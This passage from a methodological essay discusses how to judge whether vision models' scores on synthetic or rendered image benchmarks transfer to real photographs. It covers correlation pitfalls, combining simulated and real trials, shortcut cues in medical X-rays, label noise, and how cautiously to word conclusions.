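If both tests have an error of 5 points, their scores have a correlation of 225/250 = 0.90 for a group of models whose abilities have a standard deviation of 15 points, but only 25/50 = 0.50 for a group with a standard deviation of 5 points. Adding a few very weak models to a study can therefore easily raise its correlation by widening the spread of abilities, even though the tests are no more accurate.

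People usually want a benchmark to help them choose between two good models, which is harder than distinguishing a leading model from a tiny one. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the synthetic test in this example ranks two models correctly 98% of the time when their true abilities differ by 15 points, but only 66% of the time when they differ by 3.

The published correlations are also weaker across a narrower range of models. SYNCR's correlations of 0.86 and 0.92 fall to about 0.37 and 0.48 among the eight models with the highest SYNCR scores. InternVL3.5-38B, for example, came second on SYNCR with 34.3%, six points ahead of Qwen2.5-VL-32B, but was nine points behind it on MVU-Eval's questions about time. On RealityBench's tape question, Pearson's correlation falls from 0.82 to about 0.50 without the four models that did best on the renders. These lower figures are very uncertain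 with so few models, but they are closer to what someone choosing between similar models should expect.

The four best models on the rendered tapes were also among the five best on the real ones, so the synthetic test would have produced a good shortlist. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol tied for first on the renders, but GPT-6 Astra came first on the photographs, beating them by 9 and 11 points. The order of these three models on the photographs is uncertain because their 95% intervals overlap.

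Reliably ranking models with similar accuracy takes many photographs. Suppose two models differ by 3 points in accuracy, and exactly one of them is right on 20% of the photographs. The standard error of the difference is then about √(0.20/n) for *n* photographs. Reducing it to 1.5 points, half the difference, takes about 900 photographs, far more than RealityBench had for any of its three questions.

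### Combining synthetic trials with a few real ones

Synthetic tests can also make a real score more precise if some of the synthetic scenes have real counterparts. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for this called SureSim. It runs a robot controller in many simulated scenes and tests a random few of them in reality. It uses the scenes tested both ways to estimate the simulator's average error, then corrects the score from the large set of simulated scenes by that amount.

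The same idea would work for images. Suppose a model scores 80% on 5,000 rendered scenes. On another 100 scenes that also have photographs, it scores 82% on the renders and 70% on the photographs. A simple version of the estimate for photographs is

80 + (70 − 82) = 68%.

The simulator's bias cancels, so the estimate is right on average even if the renders are much easier. Whether it is more precise than the 70% from the photographs alone depends on how often the two results for a scene differ.

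| Scenes right only in the render | Scenes right only in the photograph | Standard error of the combined estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 3.3 points |
| 16 | 4 | 4.3 points |
| 21 | 9 | 5.4 points |

The estimate from photographs alone has a standard error of 4.6 points. In the first case, a tester would need about 193 photographs to match the combined estimate without renders. In the last case, adding the renders makes the estimate worse.

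In general, the renders help only if the difference between the real and synthetic results varies less than the real results do. With plenty of synthetic scenes, this means that the correlation between the two results for the same scene must be greater than

σ_synthetic / (2σ_real),

where the two σ's are the standard deviations of the results. If they are equal, the correlation has to exceed 0.5. This is a correlation across scenes for one model, so a benchmark that ranks models perfectly could still fail to meet the condition.

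Badithela and colleagues tested the method on a robot arm that picked up toy kitchen items. For one controller, the correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.72, and the method needed over 25% fewer real trials to reach an equally narrow confidence interval. For a second controller, π₀, the correlation was 0.59 and the method needed over 20% fewer real trials.

The researchers then removed one of the four starting positions from the test of π₀. The correlation dropped to about −0.05, and the simulations no longer helped at all. The removed position had been hard in both simulation and reality and had apparently accounted for most of the agreement. The simulations distinguished a hard position from an easy one but could not predict the smaller differences among the other three. Similarly, a benchmark can separate strong models from weak ones and still fail to rank the strong ones.

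The method's guarantee also assumes that the extra synthetic scenes come from the same distribution as the real ones. Badithela and colleagues only approximated this, because the objects in their extra simulations came from an online collection, not from the 120 or so they had photographed and modelled. The designer of a generated image benchmark can meet the condition by picking scenes at random from the generator's output and building real versions of them, as Arnould and colleagues could have done with their chessboards. The condition is much harder to meet with photographs from the web, which have no rendered counterparts.

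## What a transfer result can and cannot show

Suppose a model is trained on rendered scenes to detect shadows that fall the wrong way, and it scores 90% on new renders. A tester then tries it on photographs, half of them edited so that the shadow falls the wrong way. If the model scores 70%, it may have relied on halos in the renders, or it may judge shadow direction well but score lower because of clutter or bad labels. If it scores 89%, it may judge shadow direction well, or the editing may have left halos in the photographs too. Further tests can distinguish these explanations, but the score alone can't.

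### Why accuracy might drop

| Possible cause | Control |
|---|---|
| The model relies on a surface cue | A construction shift, or adding the cue to photographs and removing it |
| The image style is unfamiliar | Rebuilding some of the photographed scenes in the generator, without the cue |
| The photographs are harder | Human scores on both sets |
| The photographs' labels are less accurate | Several people relabelling a sample |
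| The answer options differ | The same options, each correct equally often in both sets |
| The model says "yes" too readily on the new images | AUC, or a new cut-off chosen on separate photographs |
| The photographs suggest an expected answer | Solved examples in the prompt, and plain images that suggest no answer |

A drop in accuracy on photographs could come from missing surface cues or from unfamiliar style, because photographs usually lack both the generator's cues and its style. If a tester rebuilds some of the photographed scenes in the generator and accuracy recovers, the content of the scenes did not cause the drop. But the rebuilt scenes must not contain halos, or accuracy could recover because the halos restore the cue. A more direct test is to paste a faint rim around a correct shadow in an otherwise unedited photograph. If the model's answer changes to "violated", it is responding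 to the rim.

Label errors in the photographs can produce a large drop by themselves. Say a model is right on 90% of two-option questions in both sets, but 10% of the photographs have the wrong label. If the model's errors are unrelated to the label errors, its measured accuracy on the photographs is

0.90 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.10 = 82%,

where the second term counts the photographs on which the model and the label are both wrong. The model is equally good on both sets and still appears to lose eight points. Some judgements are also hard for experts to agree on. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, describe seven radiologists who labelled 100 chest X-rays for pneumonia. All seven agreed on only 52.

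One set can be harder than the other even when both follow the same rules for inclusion, as ImageNet-V2 showed. Van Calster and colleagues describe a medical example in which researchers tested 104 models that predict cardiovascular disease. The median AUC fell from 0.76 on the patients used to develop the models to 0.64 on new patients. Adjusting for differences between the two groups raised it to 0.68, so about a third of the drop came from the new patients being more alike, which makes them harder to rank by risk. The equivalent for shadows would be a set of photographs in which every wrong shadow is only slightly wrong.

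A model can also keep most of its ability to tell two classes apart but have its cut-off in the wrong place. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) tested X-ray models on datasets from other institutions. F1 fell much more sharply than AUC, which doesn't depend on a cut-off. The models typically still caught most of the sick patients but wrongly flagged many more of the healthy ones. Differences in how common each disease was may also explain some of the fall in F1. A tester who reported only F1 or accuracy could mistake a badly placed cut-off for an inability to detect the disease.

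### Expectation or missing ability

The expected answer is usually easier to guess from a photograph than from a drawing. A model that relies on expectation will do well on photographs that match it and badly on those that don't. Wang and colleagues designed their study of pictures such as three-legged peacocks to distinguish a model that defaults to expectation from one that lacks the ability being tested.

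The five tasks included counting an animal's legs and naming the shape of a traffic sign. Each task had pictures that matched expectations and pictures that contradicted them, such as a diamond-shaped stop sign. An AI image model produced both kinds, so a difference in accuracy couldn't come from comparing photographs with generated pictures. Two people who didn't know the intended answer checked each picture. The solved examples in the prompt showed each answer equally often where possible, so a model couldn't gain by copying the most common one.

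If the examples only taught a model how to format its answers, accuracy should rise by similar amounts on contradictory and expected pictures. With 16 examples, the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL gained 15.1 points of accuracy on contradictory pictures and lost 1.6 points on expected ones. Part of this difference may be a ceiling effect, because accuracy on the expected pictures was already high.

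Another of their experiments avoids that problem by using no examples. They identified the parts of the image that the model represented as, for example, "peacock", and blocked the model from using them when it answered. Gemma-4 31B's accuracy at counting legs rose from 40.9% to 58.8%. Blocking the same number of randomly chosen parts helped less on all five tasks. This is good evidence that recognising the animal was causing some of the errors.

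Solved examples did not fix weak counting. Wang and colleagues also used 450 pictures, each showing 8 to 16 plain shapes. These pictures suggest no expected number, so the examples had no expectation to override. The examples improved accuracy for some numbers of shapes but not others, and accuracy fell below the zero-shot level for 10 and 15 shapes. The examples also helped less with animals that had four or five legs than with animals that had fewer.

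A tester can use the same method to interpret a drop in performance. If the model does well on plain images, fails on the photographs and recovers when given solved examples, it has the ability but often gives the expected answer instead of the one the image shows. If it also fails on plain images and the examples don't help, it probably lacks the ability. This conclusion is less secure for small models. Shuffling the answers in the examples made little difference to the small Qwen3-VL models, so they may not have been using the content of the examples.

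However, the examples lowered the two largest models' accuracy at counting the legs of ordinary animals by 6 to 7 points. The models had presumably begun to count, and made mistakes that they would have avoided by recalling how many legs the animal usually has. A transfer test made up of ordinary photographs would therefore have given higher scores to models that relied on recall.

### Why accuracy might hold

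A model may keep its accuracy on photographs because it learned the intended relation, because the photographs share the benchmark's surface cue, because it is answering from background knowledge, or because it trained on the photographs. The text-only score partly checks for background knowledge. Testing on photographs taken after the model's training ended rules out memorisation. Shared cues are the hardest to exclude, and the best evidence on them comes from medical images.

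#### Chest drains

Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, a tube that shows up on X-rays. A model can therefore detect many collapsed lungs from the tube alone, but would then miss the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis. Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, trained a network on up to 24,000 X-rays from a collection called CheXpert. They tested it on other CheXpert images and on a separate collection, NIH-CXR14. Each test had equal numbers of patients with and without a collapsed lung, and the researchers varied how many of the collapsed lungs had drains. The table gives the AUC as a percentage for the largest training set.

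| Collapsed lungs in the test | CheXpert | NIH-CXR14 |
|---|---|---|
| Half with drains | 81.0 | 74.4 |
| All with drains | 84.7 | 81.1 |
| None with drains | 76.7 | 65.5 |

If every collapsed lung in the external collection had had a drain, the network would have scored 81.1 there, compared with 81.0 on the mixed images from its own collection. A tester comparing those two figures would have concluded that it transferred perfectly. Without drains, it scored 65.5, where guessing would score 50.

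Patients with drains may differ in other ways, such as how far the lung had collapsed, so the drain may not explain the whole gap. A stronger test would be to erase only the drain from the image.

#### COVID-19 on X-rays

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many teams published models that seemed to detect the disease from chest X-rays. Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee audited such models in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2021). According to the Allen School (2021), their department at the University of Washington, they were suspicious because a model can get every answer right by recognising the dataset if all the patients with COVID-19 come from one dataset and all the others from another.

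The researchers trained networks on data collected in this way. The networks did very well on unseen images from the same data, but their accuracy fell by half on an external set. They then trained networks on a second dataset, which seemed less likely to contain such cues because its images all came from one region. Those networks did about as badly on external data. Maps of the image areas that influenced the answers highlighted text markers and the corners of the picture as well as the lungs.

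The external test exposed a problem in these experiments. But according to Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues, DeGrave and colleagues concluded that testing on external data is not enough to ensure that a model is reliable, because some cues also hold at other hospitals. They give the example of a model that judges a patient to be elderly and infers that COVID-19 is more likely, because the disease is more common in older patients. Such a model could do fairly well at any hospital where that is true, without finding any sign of disease in the lungs.

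The auditors therefore also altered the images. Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* reports that they swapped the written text between an X-ray from a patient with COVID-19 and one from a patient without it, and found that the models' performance depended on the text. The auditors recommend that every hospital in a study supply both positive and negative cases.

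Each source of photographs for a transfer test should also supply images for every answer. In the shadow test, half the photographs have been edited and half haven't, which is itself a cue. The tester could cut out the correct shadow in each unedited photograph and paste it back in the same place. Both halves would then have halos from the editing, and only the direction of the shadow would differ.

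Cues can be properties of the whole image as well as visible objects such as tubes or text. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) show in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* that an X-ray's contrast and sharpness, which depend on the machine and its settings, can serve as shortcuts for detecting COVID-19.

A tester who can't edit the images can compare matched ones instead. Van Calster and colleagues describe a network that predicted hip fractures from X-rays with an AUC of 0.78. The AUC fell to 0.67 when researchers matched patients with and without fractures on characteristics such as age and pain, and to 0.52, barely better than guessing, when they also matched on hospital variables such as the scanner model. Although the X-rays were real, the network had apparently learned very little about fractures from them.

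### How much a pass should change someone's mind

The value of a pass depends on how often a model with a shortcut would also pass. Suppose a tester decides in advance that a model passes if it loses less than five points on the photographs. Let *p* be the probability, before the test, that the model is sound, meaning that it uses the intended relation. Let *s* be the chance that a sound model passes and *c* the chance that a model using a shortcut does. After a pass, the probability that the model is sound is

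ps / (ps + (1 − p)c).

The results below assume that the model has a 50% chance of being sound and that a sound model passes 80% of the time.

| Chance that a shortcut passes | Sound, after a pass | Sound, after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 89% | 18% |
| 40% | 67% | 25% |
| 80% | 50% | 50% |

In the last row, the photographs share the cue so often that neither test result is evidence about soundness, even if the photographs are entirely real and the drop is measured precisely.

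The probability that a model is sound after a pass also depends on the starting probability. If only one in five models of this kind is sound, which might be realistic for models fine-tuned on a generator with known cues, a pass in the first row raises the probability from 20% to 67% rather than 89%.

A tester can estimate *c* by building models that use only the shortcut. For the shadow test, this could be a small network that detects the rims of shadows but not the shadows' direction. If it does well on the photographs, they share the cue with the synthetic images. Zhang and colleagues propose a similar approach for X-rays, using what they call shortcut detective models. This only works for shortcuts the tester has thought of, so the true value of *c* may be higher.

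The calculation also treats every model as either sound or unsound, but many are a mixture. For a model that reads 60% of shadows and relies on the halo in the rest, it is more useful to measure how much accuracy it loses when the cue is absent.

### One set of photographs is one setting

A medical model passes external validation when it does well on patients from another hospital or a later period. Van Calster and colleagues call a single external study "only a snapshot" and argue that passing never shows that a model is valid in general, because patients, equipment and working practices vary between places and change over time.

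A model's performance can vary widely from place to place. Researchers tested a model that predicts deaths among hospital patients with COVID-19 on 24 groups of patients from 16 countries. Its average AUC was 0.77. The 95% prediction interval, the range in which a new group's result should usually fall, ran from 0.63 to 0.87, so a team that tested the model on only one group could have found it excellent or poor.

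Photographs also come from particular settings, with their own cameras, lighting, subjects and people choosing the shots. Let τ be the standard deviation of a model's true accuracy between settings, *s* the standard error of its measured accuracy within each setting, and *K* the number of settings tested. If someone uses the average score to predict accuracy in a new setting, the typical error is

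√(τ² + (τ² + s²)/K).

Say accuracy varies between settings by 6 points and averages 75%.

| Photographs | Typical error for a new setting |
|---|---|
| 1,000 from one setting | 8.6 points |
| 10,000 from one setting | 8.5 points |
| 100 from each of ten settings | 6.4 points |

Taking ten times as many photographs from the same setting makes almost no difference. Spreading the original thousand photographs over ten settings helps much more and also lets the tester estimate τ, which is impossible with one setting.

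In the 1950s, the psychologist Egon Brunswik accused other psychologists of a double standard (Brunswik Society, 2022). They sampled people carefully but generalised freely to conditions outside the laboratory without sampling conditions at all. A benchmark study that tests dozens of models on thousands of images from one generator and one collection of photographs has a similar weakness.

Results can also go out of date. Van Calster and colleagues cite EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths after heart surgery. Its ability to rank patients by risk showed no steady decline between 2001 and 2011, but by the end of that period EuroSCORE was predicting a death rate of 7.6% when the actual rate was 2.8%.

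Van Calster and colleagues also question journals that require an external validation, because researchers may report only a favourable one. In the example where a shortcut passes 10% of the time, suppose a designer tries three independent sets of photographs and reports only the best result. A shortcut then has a 27% chance of passing at least one set (1 − 0.9³), and a sound model has a 99% chance. A reported pass therefore raises the probability of soundness from 50% to 79%, compared with 89% if the designer had tried only one set. Passing all three sets would be much stronger evidence, provided that the sets don't share a cue.

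### Whether a test has to resemble the world

All of this assumes that a synthetic result should hold for photographs. In *In Defense of External Invalidity* (1983), the psychologist Douglas Mook argued that critics often fault laboratory experiments for failing to generalise when nobody meant them to. An experiment may test what a theory predicts will happen in the laboratory, or show that something can happen, even if it rarely does. When researchers do want to generalise, an artificial setting can strengthen the case, for example if an effect appears under conditions that ought to prevent it.

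In 2018 experiments with small pixel patterns, networks struggled to compare two patterns when these could appear over a wider area. This counts against the idea that the networks had learned a general comparison, even if such patterns never appear in photographs. *MindSet* (2024) collects 30 sets of adjustable images for tests of this kind. The images come from psychology experiments, including some on visual illusions, and let researchers test specific hypotheses about whether a network sees as people do.

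Natural images can be worse than artificial ones for testing a theory. *In Praise of Artifice Reloaded* (2018) cites an objection by the neuroscientists Nicole Rust and Anthony Movshon that the statistics of natural images are hard to control and may interact with a complicated model in ways that bias the conclusions. The paper adds that unbalanced collections of photographs can hide faults in a vision model that simple artificial images reveal. It recommends alternating between natural and artificial images.

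#### Replies from advocates of natural images

Felsen and Dan (2005), in *A natural approach to studying vision*, point out that most ideas about how the brain processes images came from experiments with simple stimuli, and that more and more researchers doubted these were enough to explain everyday vision. Carvalho and Lampinen (2025), in *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science*, develop the case further. They want to extend simple experiments, not replace them.

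Behaviour can change in richer settings. In research on mice, the animals needed about 10,000 trials over several weeks to reach 67% accuracy on a standard two-choice task. Mice exploring a burrow-like maze learned an efficient route to a reward after finding it about ten times. The tasks differ too much to compare the speeds directly, but anyone who had seen only the two-choice task would have badly underestimated how fast mice can learn. Similarly, a zero-shot model that fails on strange-looking diagrams may be more capable than that result suggests.

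Their other argument is more damaging to Mook's position, because it applies even when the only aim is to test a theory. A very simple task may have many solutions, so success doesn't show which one a person or model is using. In their example, people learn which response goes with which picture. With only two or three pictures, standard reinforcement learning predicts much the same behaviour as a combination of working memory and simple association. The predictions differ clearly only when people have to learn about more pictures at once.

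This is the same problem as with the stars and moons, which the learning experiment remedied with a longer list of pictures while the task stayed as artificial as before. The argument therefore supports more varied tests, but it doesn't show that every test of a theory needs photographs. A generator can supply much of the variety through appearance and construction shifts.

#### Which claims need a transfer test

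*Promises and Perils of Experimentation* distinguishes experiments by their purpose, which could settle much of the dispute. An experiment that tests a theory has to rule out other explanations of its result, but the result doesn't have to hold elsewhere. Whether it holds elsewhere matters when researchers want to document a phenomenon, develop a theory or advise policymakers.

Mook's defence works well for the claim that a model fails in an easy case, and an artificial picture can even make the failure more striking. The defence doesn't extend to explaining failures elsewhere. Inbar (2020), in *Unjustified generalization*, makes this point about stereotype threat, the idea that people do worse on a test when reminded of a negative stereotype about their group. Laboratory demonstrations of the effect cannot, on their own, explain achievement gaps outside the laboratory. In the same way, a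 model's failure to see whether two circles overlap doesn't explain why it misreads a street scene.

The defence also covers claims that a model uses a particular process. But Carvalho and Lampinen's argument about multiple solutions applies to these claims, so the test has to be varied enough to rule out other processes.

Mook's argument does not support the claim that a model will do well on photographs. Even *External validity is more than skin deep* (1982), a defence of laboratory research on aggression, accepts that whether results generalise is an empirical question. It also argues that the meaning people attach to the situation matters more than how realistic it looks. For a vision model, this suggests that making renders look more like photographs may help less than making sure the question requires the same judgement in both.

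*Promises and Perils of Experimentation* warns that laboratory experiments can produce effects that inspire theories, which then shape the next experiments, until the theories and experiments fit each other well but explain nothing outside the laboratory. Something similar could happen with a popular generator if researchers develop training methods to raise scores on it and then use it to judge those methods. Even people who only want to test theories therefore have a reason to test on photographs occasionally.

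### Wording the conclusion

The word "validated" is best avoided. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* warns that it has no clear definition and that readers may wrongly take it as approval for use. *Externally Validated Deep Learning Analysis of Chest Radiographs* uses the word in its title, but its text is a better guide to careful wording. The test images came from one hospital, and only 59 of the patients had viral pneumonia other than COVID-19. The paper calls the result initial external validation, "not evidence of multi-site transportability", and says shortcuts remain possible because the researchers did not mask markers or borders to look for them.

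The table suggests wording for the most common patterns of results.

| Results | Wording they would justify |
|---|---|
| The model fails on simple drawings, with no transfer test | "The model fails even on drawings this simple. We don't know how it does on photographs." |
| Accuracy drops on photographs, with no controls | "Accuracy was 20 points lower on these photographs. We don't know why." |
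| Accuracy drops on photographs and on a construction shift, while people do equally well on every set | "The model probably relies in part on how the generator makes its images." |
| Accuracy drops on photographs but not on a construction shift, and people's accuracy drops as much | "The photographs are harder. We found no sign of a shortcut." |
| Accuracy drops on photographs but recovers with solved examples, and is high on plain images | "The model can make this judgement but often defaults to what it expects." |
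| Accuracy drops on photographs, stays low with solved examples, and is low on plain images | "The model probably can't make this judgement reliably." |
| Accuracy holds on one set of photographs, with no check for shared cues | "Accuracy held on this set of photographs." |
| Accuracy holds on several sets from different sources, with known cues balanced and a text-only score near guessing | "The model has probably learned the intended relation and should do about as well on similar photographs." |
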